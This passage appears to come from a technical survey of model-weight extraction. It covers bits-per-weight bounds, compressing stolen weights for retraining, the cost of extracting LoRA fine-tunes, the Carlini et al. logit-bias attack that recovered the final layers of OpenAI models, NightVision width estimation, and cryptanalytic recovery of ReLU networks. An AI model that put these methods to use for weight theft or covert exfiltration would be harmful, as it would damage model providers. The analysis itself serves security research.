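| 8-bit integer | 8 | 4–5 | 0.13 | 0.07–0.08 |
| 4-bit integer, scaled in small groups | 4 | 3.1–3.6 | 0.07 | 0.05–0.06 |
| 4-bit integer, plain | 4 | 0.6–1.0 | 0.07 | 0.01–0.02 |

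The last row is a poor guide to real services. In the plain format, a few very large weights stretch the range, so most of the others are rounded to a handful of the 16 available values. Scaling small groups of weights separately avoids much of this and keeps the model more accurate. The entropy figures are calculated for each weight separately, so a pattern linking the weights would reduce b further.

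Knowing the exponents probably saves the attacker much less than the table suggests. Under the fourfold rule for sampled text, the last bits take the most tokens to learn. The exponent is coarse information that an attacker would learn early anyway. Knowing it beforehand makes the early tokens less informative, so R falls along with b, and the attacker still has to get the fine detail in the mantissa from the outputs. If the attacker would have learned the coarse bits at one per token, knowing five of them saves five tokens per weight out of what may be millions.

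### Symmetries

b is also slightly lower because some changes to the weights leave the model's behaviour the same. If C settings of the weights are equivalent and equally likely, the attacker has log2 C fewer bits to learn, as *Getting Free Bits Back from Rotational Symmetries in LLMs* (He, Flamich and Hernández-Lobato, 2024) explains.

For a layer with m neurons, C is m!, the number of ways to order them, and log2 m! is about m(log2 m − 1.44). In a model of width h, the matrices on either side of the layer hold 2hm weights, so the saving per weight is

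(log2 m − 1.44)/(2h).

In the earlier example of 16,384 neurons in a model of width 4,096, reordering the neurons saves 0.0015 bits per weight. Reordering the 384 routed experts in a layer of DeepSeek-V4-Pro saves less than 3,000 bits for the whole layer.

The weights of attention layers can be changed in more ways without changing the model's output. An attention head multiplies its input by a query matrix and a key matrix, and its output depends only on their combined effect, so any invertible transformation applied to one can be undone in the other. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) considered using this as a defence against an intruder who copies weights off a server piece by piece. The server would keep changing the transformation so that pieces copied at different times didn't fit together. The researchers found that an intruder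 could largely undo the changes with a standard matrix decomposition.

For a head with 128 dimensions in a model of width 4,096, the transformation has 128² free numbers and the two matrices together have 2 × 4,096 × 128 weights, so at most 1.6% of those weights are redundant. If every matrix in the model had the same share of redundant weights, b would fall from 11 to about 10.8.

"Getting Free Bits Back from Rotational Symmetries in LLMs" reports saving 3% to 5% of the bits, but on models that had first been pruned with SliceGPT. This pruning method inserts extra matrices that make it possible to rotate whole layers, which can't be done in a standard transformer.

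### Compressing a model for theft

An intruder who has reached the weights can shrink them much further by accepting an imperfect copy. Brown and colleagues developed a method that divides the weights into small groups, replaces each group with the nearest entry in a shared codebook, and encodes the remaining error in the same way, up to four times. The thief rebuilds approximate weights from the codes and repairs the damage by training the model again. Ordinary compression for running a model can't rely on a repair that takes so much compute, but a thief has to do it only once.

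The repair used 1 billion tokens for Qwen2-1.5B, a small open model from Alibaba that was originally trained on 7 trillion. The repair of Qwen2-7B used only 50 million. The table shows accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25%, and loss on C4, a collection of web text.

| Model | Bits per weight | MMLU accuracy | Loss on C4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B, original | 16 | 56.5% | 3.28 |
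| Compressed and retrained | 2.03 | 55.5% | 3.33 |
| Compressed and retrained | 1.15 | 54.9% | 3.69 |
| Compressed and retrained | 0.58 | 48.4% | 4.27 |
| Random weights, same retraining | none | 25.6% | 6.07 |
| Qwen2-7B, original | 16 | 70.5% | 2.55 |
| Compressed and retrained | 3.01 | 65.5% | 2.81 |
| Compressed and retrained | 2.26 | 61.2% | 3.16 |
| Compressed and retrained | 1.5 | 48.5% | 3.22 |

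At 1.15 bits per weight, the smaller model lost only 1.6 percentage points on the exam. The compressed codes must have preserved most of the model's knowledge. Retraining alone didn't produce that score, since a network that started with random weights still scored at chance after training on the same 1 billion tokens.

But the copy is less faithful than the exam score suggests. It predicts ordinary web text noticeably worse, with loss up by 0.41 nats (0.59 bits) per token. Qwen2-7B lost 22 points at 1.5 bits per weight. Its smaller retraining budget may explain that, but the result doesn't support the idea that larger models are easier to compress.

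Brown and colleagues suggest that Llama-3-70B might compress to 0.1 bits per weight, a 160-fold reduction. Their evidence is that the average squared difference between the original and compressed weights stayed very low. They didn't retrain or test the compressed model, so the experiment didn't establish that a working model could be recovered. Squared error also depends on the size of the weights, so if a model's weights are small, even replacing them all with zero gives a small error. For independent weights drawn from a bell curve, any compression to 0.1 bits per weight must leave an average squared error of at least 87% of their variance. A good copy at that size would therefore require strong patterns among the weights.

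If each token revealed one bit and the attacker needed only 1.15 bits per weight, the forward passes to extract Qwen2-1.5B would take 0.00008 of the compute used to train it, down from 0.0011 at 16 bits per weight. Retraining would take more compute than those forward passes, at about 0.00014 of the original training compute.

However, someone who only queries the API can't use this method, because computing the codes requires the weights. The outputs come from the full-precision model and don't identify the codebook entry nearest to a given group. An outsider could in principle search for the small model that best matches the outputs, but the existence of a good 1.15-bit code doesn't provide a way to find it. The experiment lowers the number of bits needed to describe an acceptable substitute, but it doesn't reduce b, which measures uncertainty about the actual weights.

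The two attackers also extract information at different speeds. An intruder can hide chosen pieces of the weights in the server's replies, so every hidden bit gives the intruder new information. Brown and colleagues consider an attack on a model with 1.8 trillion parameters, using up to 200,000 compromised accounts. Each account receives ten pages of text a day, and a tenth of the bits carry hidden data. By their formula, sending the 16-bit weights would take about 16 years, or about six months with 32-fold compression.

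### What capacity estimates measure

Studies of how much language models can memorize report figures of a few bits per parameter, which are easy to mistake for b. In *Physics of Language Models* (2024), Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on artificial facts and found that the models could store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, even after the weights were reduced to 8 bits each.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on random sequences of tokens, which contain no patterns to learn. They knew exactly how many bits each dataset contained, so they could measure what a model had memorized by subtracting the bits still needed to encode the dataset with the model's help. As they increased the amount of data, the amount memorized rose to a plateau of about 3.6 bits per parameter in models with up to 20 million parameters.

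These experiments measure how much the weights reveal about the training data. In symbols, this is

H(weights) − H(weights | training data).

The subtracted term measures how uncertain someone with the data would still be about the weights, because training also depends on random choices such as the starting weights. An attacker has to resolve that uncertainty too. Morris and colleagues prove that what a model memorizes can't exceed the entropy of its weights, so a capacity estimate is a lower limit on the entropy of the models in the experiment. The estimate is consistent with the 11 bits measured by compression.

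Training in a 32-bit format instead of a 16-bit one doubled the storage per weight but raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight. Most of the added bits were not used to store data.

Capacity also depends on the task. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied a similar test to models that had to memorize random labels and found about 0.8 bits per parameter. For r = 20, putting 0.8, 2 or 3.6 into the formula gives extraction ratios of 0.013, 0.033 or 0.06, but none of these measures the compute needed to recover the weights. They are a better guide to how much an equally capable copy might have to learn.

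Larger models can store more facts, so an attacker can learn something useful about a model's size by testing which facts it knows. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) uses this link to estimate how many parameters a closed model has.

### A private fine-tune of a public model

The most useful thing an attacker could realistically know is that the target is a fine-tuned version of a public model, which its owner trained further on private data. Identifying the public model takes only 20 bits, even with a million candidates, and the attacker then only has to learn how fine-tuning changed the weights.

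Many owners fine-tune with low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and adds a small correction to each matrix:

W′ = W + γBA.

W is the public matrix, γ is a fixed scaling factor, and B and A are thin matrices whose shared inner dimension is the rank. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret*, a rank-1 correction to all the layers of Llama 3.1 8B has about 3 million parameters and a rank-256 correction has 700 million. A rank-16 correction should therefore have about 44 million parameters, or 0.7 billion bits at 16 bits each. Dividing by the model's 8 billion weights gives b = 0.09 bits per weight.

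The forward passes still run the whole model, so extracting a correction of K bits takes 2NK/R FLOP. Fine-tuning with LoRA on T tokens takes about 4NT FLOP, because LoRA skips the gradients for the frozen weights and so saves 2N of the usual 6N FLOP per token. This is consistent with Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, which puts LoRA at about 67% of the compute for full fine-tuning. The ratio of extraction to fine-tuning compute is then K/(2RT).

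An owner can also change all the weights. *BitDelta* (2024) replaced each change with its sign, at one bit per weight, plus a shared scale for each matrix, and kept most of the fine-tuned model's performance. Like the codebook method, this requires access to the weights, and exact recovery would take more bits.

The table assumes one bit per token, 15 trillion tokens of original training and 1 billion tokens of fine-tuning.

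| What the attacker has to learn | Bits | Compute relative to original training | Compute relative to fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights, no public base | 128 billion | 0.0028 | not applicable |
| Sign of every change | 8 billion | 0.00018 | 2.7 |
| Rank-256 correction | 11 billion | 0.00025 | 5.6 |
| Rank-16 correction | 0.7 billion | 0.000016 | 0.35 |
| Rank-1 correction | 48 million | 0.000001 | 0.024 |

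A thief who can download the original model for free avoids only the fine-tuning, so extraction should be compared with fine-tuning rather than with the original training. All these extractions take a tiny fraction of the original training compute, but extracting the larger corrections takes more compute than the fine-tuning. For a rank-16 correction, extraction takes as much compute as fine-tuning on 350 million tokens. A thief might still prefer extraction if the private data were expensive or impossible to obtain.

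R is likely to be lower here as well, because the attacker can run the public model and predict most of what the fine-tuned one will write. If the two models' predictions differ by an average of 0.05 bits per token, the attacker learns at most that much per token on average. Extracting the rank-16 correction would then take 14 billion tokens and seven times the fine-tuning compute. Asking about subjects on which the two models disagree would raise R.

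Under the fourfold rule, the number of unknowns matters more than the number of bits in each. With the same assumptions as for sampled text, learning 8 bits of each of the 44 million numbers would take about 45 billion tokens. Those tokens would use 0.1% of the original training compute, compared with 18% for learning 8 bits of every weight, but still 22 times the compute for the fine-tuning.

Knowing the public model also makes solving for the unknowns far more realistic. The compute for ordinary elimination grows with the cube of the number of unknowns, so solving for 44 million unknowns would take 8% of the training compute, compared with about 470,000 times the training compute to solve for all 8 billion weights. Elimination assumes linear equations, and the real ones aren't linear, but a linear approximation may be reasonable for a small correction to known weights.

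Reinforcement learning may need even smaller corrections. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained 13 numbers in an 8-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and reached 91% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. At 16 bits each, the numbers hold 208 bits. If an attacker knew the public model and how the 13 numbers alter its weights, the counting bound would be 208 tokens at one bit per token. Training on demonstrations required updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to reach the same performance.

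### Code, data and random seed

In the extreme case, the attacker knows the training code, the data and the random seed, which determines all the program's random choices. Running the same program on the same inputs gives the same weights, so b is almost zero and the counting bound requires almost no queries. The value of b isn't exactly zero because large computations on many chips can round differently from one run to the next.

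This knowledge reduces the counting bound to zero, but it doesn't save the attacker any compute. To get the weights, the attacker still has to run the program, which means training the model again for 6ND FLOP.

Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string, illustrates the same point. For someone who already has the training data, a trained model can have a very short description, such as the name of the dataset, a few settings and a seed. Kolmogorov complexity doesn't count the program's running time. Without the data, this description is no longer short, because it has to include the data. Morris and Sitawarin's paper puts 15 trillion training tokens at about 7 terabytes, while the 16-bit weights of an 8-billion-parameter model take up 16 gigabytes.

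Reinforcement learning again gives a more extreme case. Thinking Machines Lab argues that each attempt at a problem supplies about one bit, because the score shows only whether the answer was good. DeepSeek trained its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero from V3 by reinforcement learning, using 5.3 million attempts. Someone who had V3 and knew everything about the training except the scores would lack about 5.3 million bits, less than a megabyte, for a model with 671 billion parameters. To get the weights from those bits, they would have to repeat the whole reinforcement-learning run.

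Using partial knowledge to recover the weights can take more compute than the original training. Suppose the attacker knows everything except ten yes-or-no settings in the training program. Only 10 bits are missing, and a single token could carry that many. But if the only way to test a combination of settings is to train a model with it, trying all 1,024 combinations takes 1,024 times the original training compute. If the missing information were a 64-bit seed instead, there would be 2^64 runs to try.

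The cost of using prior knowledge therefore has to be added to the cost of the queries:

total ratio = b/(3rRf) + (compute to turn the knowledge and answers into weights)/(6ND).

Brown and colleagues use a similar test for an intruder, who must use less than a chosen fraction of the training compute for compression, alignment and retraining combined. In the cases above, shorter descriptions take more compute to decode. A graphics chip can expand 11-bit weights while the model is running. Retraining the 1.15-bit version of Qwen2-1.5B takes about 0.014% of the original training compute, and rebuilding a model's weights from a seed takes all of it.

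## The final layer of OpenAI's models

In early 2024, Carlini and colleagues used the answers of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, to recover each model's last layer for less than $20 in API fees. This appears to be the only published recovery of weights from a language model that a company was selling access to at the time. OpenAI gave permission beforehand and confirmed that the attack worked, and the researchers then deleted the weights. OpenAI has since retired both models, and most providers have removed the API features that made the attack cheap.

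### Why the outputs reveal the last layer

The h numbers from which the last layer computes the logits are called the hidden state, where h is the model's width. The layer multiplies the hidden state by a matrix W, which has h columns and one row for each token in the vocabulary:

logits = W × hidden state.

In a model with 50,000 tokens and a width of 1,024, each list of 50,000 logits therefore depends on only 1,024 numbers.

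Suppose the width is 1, the vocabulary has three tokens and W is the column (2, −1, 3). A hidden state of 1 gives the logits (2, −1, 3), and a hidden state of 2 gives (4, −2, 6). The logits for every prompt lie on one line in three-dimensional space. Someone who sees only the logits can tell that the width is 1 and can use the line's direction to find W up to a scale factor. They can't determine the scale, because W = (4, −2, 6) with hidden states half as large would produce the same logits.

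In a model of width h, each prompt produces a list of logits, and these lists span at most h dimensions. The lists from the first h prompts are usually independent, and every later list is a weighted sum of them. Rounding makes these sums slightly inexact, so Carlini and colleagues used singular value decomposition, which finds the perpendicular directions in which a set of vectors spreads out and gives each direction a singular value that measures the spread. The first h singular values are large, and the rest are close to zero because they reflect only rounding errors.

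The number of large values is the width. The corresponding directions give W × G, where G is an unknown h-by-h matrix, like the unknown scale in the example. Carlini and colleagues proved that outputs alone cannot determine W exactly, because rotating the hidden states and adjusting all the layers to match leaves every output unchanged.

This calculation takes far less compute than solving for the weights in the general case. Babbage's last layer has about 103 million weights, and ordinary elimination with that many unknowns would take about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, more than Chinchilla's whole training run. The decomposition takes on the order of the vocabulary size times h², or about 2 × 10^11 FLOP.

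### Tests on open models

Carlini and colleagues first tried the method on open models, whose weights they could check. For Pythia 1.4B, which has a width of 2,048, each new prompt's logits added another large singular value until there were 2,048, and then the count stopped rising. The automatic estimate of width was correct to within 1 for five of the six models, including LLaMA 65B, which has a width of 8,192. The exception was GPT-2 Small, which has a width of 768 but uses only 757 dimensions at its normal numerical precision. The method found 757.

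To check the recovered weights, the researchers chose the matrix G that best aligned them with the real ones and measured the remaining difference. For Pythia 1.4B, the typical error was 3 × 10^-5, compared with 2 × 10^-2 for randomly initialized weights. The error was therefore about 670 times smaller, equivalent to a little over 9 bits of precision per weight.

### The attack on OpenAI's models

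No production API that Carlini and colleagues knew of returned every logit. OpenAI's API returned the logprobs of the five most likely tokens and offered a logit-bias setting. An attacker could use that setting to raise a token's logit until the token entered the top five and the API returned its logprob. Subtracting the known increase then gave the token's original logit relative to the others. One query could reveal four logits this way.

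The attacker needs a logit for every token in the vocabulary from each of at least h prompts, or about as many logits as W has entries. Each query yields four logits, so the attack takes about a quarter as many queries as W has entries.

| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimated) |
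| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimated) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimated) |

The researchers published recovery errors only for ada and babbage. For the other three models, they only estimated the cost of extracting the final layer, to protect the weights. OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct but asked the researchers not to publish the two for gpt-3.5-turbo.

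Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, discovered the same weakness independently and did publish an estimate. They collected nearly 6,000 sets of probabilities from gpt-3.5-turbo, and the singular values dropped between the 4,600th and the 4,650th. They guessed that the true width was 4,096, because developers usually choose powers of two and any faulty outputs would make the width look larger. They then inferred from the sizes of other models with that width that gpt-3.5-turbo used about 7 billion parameters per token. This inference is much less certain than the measurement, because models of the same width can have different numbers of layers.

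Finlayson and colleagues calculated that recovering the layer would cost $512 if the API always gave the same answer to the same query, and $2,724 if it switched among four slightly different versions of the model, as OpenAI's API seemed to do. The two groups' estimates are consistent, since both come to about $5 per million queries and differ mainly in how many queries the attack would need.

### How many bits each query gave

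The recovered weights were less precise than 16 bits each, with a typical error of 5 × 10^-4 for ada and 7 × 10^-4 for babbage. If the two models' weights are about as large as those in the open models, these errors are 30 to 40 times smaller than random values would give, which amounts to about 5 bits of precision per weight.

Extracting the final layer took fewer than 20 million queries for ada and fewer than 40 million for babbage. At 5 bits per weight, each query therefore gave the attacker at least 13 bits about the weights. This is a rare measurement comparable to R, the number of bits learned per visible token, and is far higher than the one bit assumed in most of the earlier calculations. The high rate depended on an API that returned five precise numbers with a token and let the attacker choose which tokens those numbers described.

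The forward passes took very little compute. The shortest possible query uses two tokens, one in and one out. If ada has 350 million parameters, 20 million such queries take about 3 × 10^16 FLOP. OpenAI hasn't published ada's training data, but if OpenAI used 300 billion tokens, as it did for the largest GPT-3 model, training took 6 × 10^20 FLOP. On these assumptions, extracting the layer took less than 0.005% of the training compute.

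### How much of the model this is

The number of weights in the last layer is the vocabulary size times the width. GPT-3's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, which gives 51 million weights for ada and 103 million for babbage. OpenAI never published the two models' total sizes, but its GPT-3 models of the same widths have about 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters. If ada and babbage are those sizes, the attack recovered about 15% of ada's weights and 8% of babbage's.

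The share is usually much lower for larger models. The last layer grows in proportion to the model's width, h, but most of the other matrices grow with h², and large models also have more layers. The table gives the share for ada, babbage and four open models.

| Model | Vocabulary | Width | Weights in the last layer | Share of all weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada (assumed size) | 50,257 | 1,024 | 51 million | 15% |
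| babbage (assumed size) | 50,257 | 2,048 | 103 million | 8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 128,256 | 4,096 | 525 million | 6.5% |
| LLaMA 7B | 32,000 | 4,096 | 131 million | 1.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 151,936 | 2,048 | 311 million | 1.0% |
| LLaMA 65B | 32,000 | 8,192 | 262 million | 0.4% |

The attacker does not know the matrix G, which has h² entries, so about 1 million of ada's 51 million numbers remain undetermined.

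An attacker who already had the last layer of LLaMA 65B would need only 0.4% fewer bits to get the rest. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning the layer, except that the width suggests something about the model's size and that the layer might help future attacks.

### Why the price doesn't extend to deeper layers

The attack cost 8 to 12 cents per million weights for ada and babbage. If the same price applied to every layer, extracting a model with 1 trillion parameters would cost about $100,000. The earlier estimate, for one bit per token at the GPT-6.2 Sol price, was $320 million. But the method relies on two properties of the last layer that the deeper layers lack.

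The attacker sees the last layer's output with no unknown nonlinear step in between. That output is much wider than the hidden state, so the logits lie in a low-dimensional subspace. If the vocabulary were smaller than the hidden width h, the logits could fill all the available dimensions, and the attacker could not use the singular values to find h or the layer's weight matrix W.

Once the attacker has W × G, they can work back from the logits to the hidden state, up to the same unknown change of basis. But every earlier layer adds its result to a running total, and the last layer receives only that total, after rescaling. To recover the earlier layers, the attacker would have to separate the contributions of dozens of them, each of which applies nonlinear functions to an input the attacker can't see. Carlini and colleagues found "no obvious methodology" for going beyond a single layer.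 Researchers have recovered inner layers only in much smaller networks or with more access than a production API gives.

Even for the last layer, determining more of G takes a lot of compute. Most language models rescale the hidden state to a fixed length just before the last layer, so the hidden states lie on a sphere. Multiplying by W stretches this sphere into an ellipsoid, the many-dimensional version of an oval. An attacker who worked out the ellipsoid's exact shape from the logits would know W up to a rotation, which has about half as many unknown numbers as G.

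Fitting the ellipsoid takes about h²/2 lists of logits instead of h, where h is the model's width, and the compute grows as h^6. For LLaMA 65B, whose width is 8,192, h^6 is 3 × 10^23, about half the FLOP used to train Chinchilla, although the constant factor could change the comparison. The attacker would gain only about 34 million more numbers, or 0.05% of the model.

The queries would also cost far more per number. With a width of 4,096, the attacker would need about 8.4 million lists of logits. Once W × G is known, 4,096 logits from a list are enough to work out the rest, so the attacker would need 34 billion logits in total. At four logits per query and $5 per million queries, they would cost about $43,000 and determine 8.4 million more numbers, or over $5,000 per million numbers. By the estimates for gpt-3.5-turbo, recovering the layer itself would have cost between $1 and $7 per million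 weights.

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, tested ellipsoid fitting on a language model with 1 million parameters and a width of 64. The recovered values closely matched the real ones. They concluded that known methods couldn't recover these values for a production-scale model. They proposed using the ellipsoid as a signature that would let a provider check whether a set of probabilities came from its model and would be very hard for outsiders to forge.

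An attacker might also be able to find G if the weights are stored at low precision. If every entry of W must be one of a few allowed values, normally only one G will fit them all. Carlini and colleagues note that finding it would give a nearly exact copy of the layer, but the search is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

### How the restrictions changed the cost

After Carlini and colleagues reported the attack, OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to prevent it or make it more expensive. OpenAI stopped logit bias from affecting the logprobs it returned. It had already blocked a cheaper method in 2023, when it stopped returning logprobs for prompt tokens.

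Carlini and colleagues measured how such limits affect the number of queries needed to recover one logit.

| What the API offers | Queries per logit | Bits of precision |
|---|---|---|
| Five logprobs and a free choice of bias | 0.25 | 23.0 |
| One logprob and a bias of −1 or 0 | 1.0 | 6.1 |
| No logprobs, but a free choice of bias | 3.7 | 18.0 |

Hiding the logprobs but still allowing logit bias means the attack needs about 15 times as many queries. The attacker can still adjust the bias until two tokens tie, and the size of the adjustment gives the difference between their logits. Even so, extracting ada's layer at the 2024 price per query would have cost only about $60.

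Stealing the final layer is one of the few cases where a known method comes close to the counting bound. If the API lets the attacker bias 300 tokens at once, each answer picks out one of about 300 possibilities, so it carries at most 8.2 bits. Carlini and colleagues calculate that determining a logit to 18 bits of precision therefore takes at least three queries, and their method used 3.7 per logit. Their bound assumes that each logit is equally likely to fall anywhere in a wide range, and a more realistic assumption would lower it.

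The 2024 changes made the attack more expensive but did not rule it out. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* notes that an attacker who has recovered the layer up to G needs only about h logits per new prompt, rather than one for every token in the vocabulary. For a model like gpt-3.5-turbo, this reduces the number of queries from 20,000 to 800. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) still describes OpenAI's API as offering logit bias and the logprob of the most likely token, which together let an attacker find any other token's logprob through repeated queries.

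Most commercial providers have now removed the bias, which stops the method. A provider could also keep the API unchanged and disguise the model's width. Carlini and colleagues added extra columns to GPT-2 Small's last layer and fed them random noise too weak to affect the predictions much. This made the model's width appear to be 1,024 instead of 768.

### NightVision

The NightVision attack, which Ellis and colleagues published in July 2026, uses the same low-dimensional pattern as the 2024 attacks. Without a logit bias, the attacker can't choose which logprobs to see and has to wait until the model happens to pick the same tokens under many prompts.

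This is slow because the last few tokens take much longer to appear than the first. The researchers estimate that the number of queries grows roughly as V × P × ln P, where V is the vocabulary size and P is the number of prompts. With 100,000 tokens and 20,000 prompts, that is about 2 × 10^10 queries, which was also the largest query budget in the experiments. The researchers shortened the wait by setting the temperature to 2 and using strings of unusual characters as prompts, which left the model's next-token probabilities spread over many tokens.

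The width is also harder to read from the resulting singular values. They dropped sharply at the width in the 2024 attacks, but in NightVision they fall gradually, so the program has to find the point where the curve bends most.

The error averaged 23% across the 32 open models, which had 135 million to 30 billion parameters, but it varied widely. The estimated width was exactly right for four models and within 10% for another eight. The error averaged 9% for mixture-of-experts models and ranged from 49% to 64% for the hardest dense models. Llama 3.1 8B was one of the failures because even the largest budget didn't produce enough data for the bend to appear in the right place.

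The researchers compared NightVision's token use with that of the 2024 method for an API that returns one logprob and allows a bias. For the 23 configurations where NightVision came within 30% of the true width, it used 12 to 190 times as many tokens as the older method, with a median of about 50. For two OLMo models with 7 billion parameters, the ratio was about 33. NightVision took about 450 billion tokens per model, while the older method would take about 14 billion by the researchers' formula.

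The comparison favors NightVision, because those 14 billion tokens would recover the whole last layer up to G, while NightVision doesn't recover any weights. To find only the width, the older method needs slightly more than h logits per prompt instead of one for each of the 100,352 tokens in the vocabulary. This cuts its cost by a further factor of about 24, so the restrictions made finding the width of these models roughly 800 times as expensive.

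The same researchers estimated the number of layers and the total number of parameters from the server's response times. For models with at least 3 billion parameters, these estimates were off by about 53% on average, given an accurate width. The timing measurements used only 10 million tokens, but the counting bound doesn't cover response times.

NightVision uses a median of about 4 × 10^11 tokens, within a range of 10^11 to 10^12, to estimate a single integer. At $1 per million tokens, the median would cost $400,000, whereas finding the width of a gpt-3.5-turbo model cost $200 to $800 in 2024. At one bit per token and 16 bits per weight, the counting bound also requires 4 × 10^11 visible tokens for all the weights of a 25-billion-parameter model.

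The two totals match in the number of tokens the server processes, if the attacker in the counting bound uses short prompts and long replies, but not in visible output. Only about one in 40 of NightVision's tokens is visible, which leaves about 10 billion visible tokens in the median budget. By the counting bound, that would be enough for a model with about 600 million parameters, which is still larger than several of the models in the test.

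## Exact recovery of small networks and transformer blocks

Researchers have recovered whole neural networks from their outputs, but only networks far smaller than a language model. They have also recovered parts of real language models by querying a single block directly, which a text-only API doesn't allow. The field is called cryptanalytic extraction because it uses methods for finding a cipher's secret key from chosen inputs and their outputs. These attacks show how many queries a working method needs compared with the counting bound.

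### Bends in a ReLU network

The early attacks targeted ReLU networks, where a neuron is on only when the sum of its weighted inputs and a constant, the bias, exceeds zero. As long as no neuron switches on or off, the output changes at a constant rate as the input moves. The output is therefore piecewise linear, and each bend is where a neuron switches.

Take a network with two inputs and one neuron:

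f(x, y) = 3 × max(0, 2x − y − 1).

The output is zero wherever 2x − y is less than 1. Past the line 2x − y = 1, it rises by 6 for each unit of x and falls by 3 for each unit of y. An attacker who measures the slopes on both sides of the line sees a change of (6, −3), which is proportional to the neuron's weights, (2, −1). The position of the line then gives the bias. The attacker can't separate the factor of 3 from the weights, but the neuron's outgoing weights can absorb it. Any other neurons in the network contribute the same slope on both sides of the line, so subtracting one slope from the other removes their contribution.

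The attacker can't tell from the bend which side the neuron is active on, so the sign of its weights is still unknown. The functions max(0, z) and max(0, −z) bend at the same place and differ only by z, a linear function that the rest of the network could supply. A layer with n neurons has 2^n possible combinations of signs. Once the attacker has the first layer's weights and signs, they can compute its outputs for any input and repeat the procedure on the next layer.

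Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov developed this attack in 2020. It is commonly quoted as recovering about 100,000 parameters with 2^21.5 queries (roughly 3 million), or 30 per parameter. If each answer is one 64-bit number, the attacker receives 1,900 bits per parameter, about 120 times the size of a 16-bit weight. Some of this excess is unavoidable with this method, because measuring the slope in all 784 directions of a small image takes 785 queries on each side of a bend, or about two per weight. The attacker must also search for the bends and will find many of them repeatedly.

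The 2020 attack found the signs with a search that takes exponential time. In 2024, Canales-Martínez and colleagues replaced it with a polynomial-time search and extracted a network with 1.2 million parameters, according to *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (Shi and Fu, 2026). Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, has about 500 times as many parameters.

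### Networks that return only a label

These attacks need the network's exact numerical scores, but many classifiers return only the most likely label, such as "dog" or "car". In 2025, Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues proposed an attack on ReLU networks that needs only these labels. They claimed that the compute it requires grows only polynomially with the number of neurons and layers.

The attack uses the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which two labels tie. This boundary also consists of flat pieces and bends where a neuron switches. The attacker proceeds as follows:

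1. Take two inputs with different labels and repeatedly halve the distance between them until they meet at the boundary.
2. Follow the boundary in a straight line until it turns away, which marks a bend.
3. Measure the direction of the flat piece on each side of the bend by searching for the boundary along every input coordinate.
4. Work out which bends belong to the same neuron, and combine them to get that neuron's weights up to a scale factor and a sign.
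5. Find the sign, then move on to the next layer.

The polynomial claim assumes that the attacker can find bends for every neuron without too many queries. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025) argued in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* that this assumption fails in deep networks, because some neurons are on for almost every input. A neuron that never switches produces no bend. The attacker can ignore a neuron that is always off, since it contributes nothing, but one that is always on affects every later layer.

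They trained 20-layer networks with 256 neurons per hidden layer on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and on a similar set of clothing images. In each layer they looked for the neuron least likely to turn on and the one least likely to turn off, and both probabilities fell exponentially with depth. They also collected a million bends and found that the number belonging to each neuron was proportional to how often the neuron switched. So an attacker would almost never find a bend for a neuron that turns off for only one input in a billion.

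Leaving such a neuron out doesn't work either. Ito and colleagues removed one always-on neuron from the ninth layer and tried to recover the tenth. Using more bends reduced the error at first, but the error then levelled off above zero.

Their solution, cross-layer extraction, relies on the fact that an always-on neuron is linear. The attacker can fold its weights into the next layer and recover the combined weights from that layer's bends. The copy matches the original as long as the neuron stays on, which it does for nearly every input. Their objection therefore applies to recovering every neuron exactly, and a copy that is almost always right may still be practical.

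Two papers from 2026 made label-only attacks more practical, but neither refutes the objection. In *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (August 2026), Chen, Tang and colleagues accepted the polynomial claim in theory and worked on shortening the time needed to group bends by neuron. Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues had left this step out of their running times because comparing every pair among a million bends would have taken weeks.

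Chen and colleagues replaced the slow comparison with much simpler tests. For the second layer of a network with 64 inputs and four hidden layers of 64 neurons, this cut the estimated running time from about 1,480 hours to 4.2 hours. They recovered the first two layers and 26 of the 64 neurons in the third, but not the neurons' signs. The number of queries still rose steeply from layer to layer.

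Ito, Miura and Todo (2026), who raised the objection, report in their September paper, *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, what they believe is the first complete label-only extraction of trained deep ReLU networks without any internal access. Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues had recently added a complete demonstration, but on an artificial, untrained network. Its weights were orthogonal, and its biases kept each neuron on for about half of the inputs, which made the signs much easier to find. Their experiments on a trained network still used information from inside it.

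The September paper's main advance is a way to find the signs without further queries. When a neuron is on, its weights help determine the direction of the decision boundary. The method compares the boundary's direction on the two sides of each bend and looks for the side where the neuron's weights affect it. On a network with five hidden layers of 128 neurons, it got 506 of 510 signs right from 50 bends per neuron, while the earlier method got 337 from the same bends. The test supplied exact values for everything except the signs.

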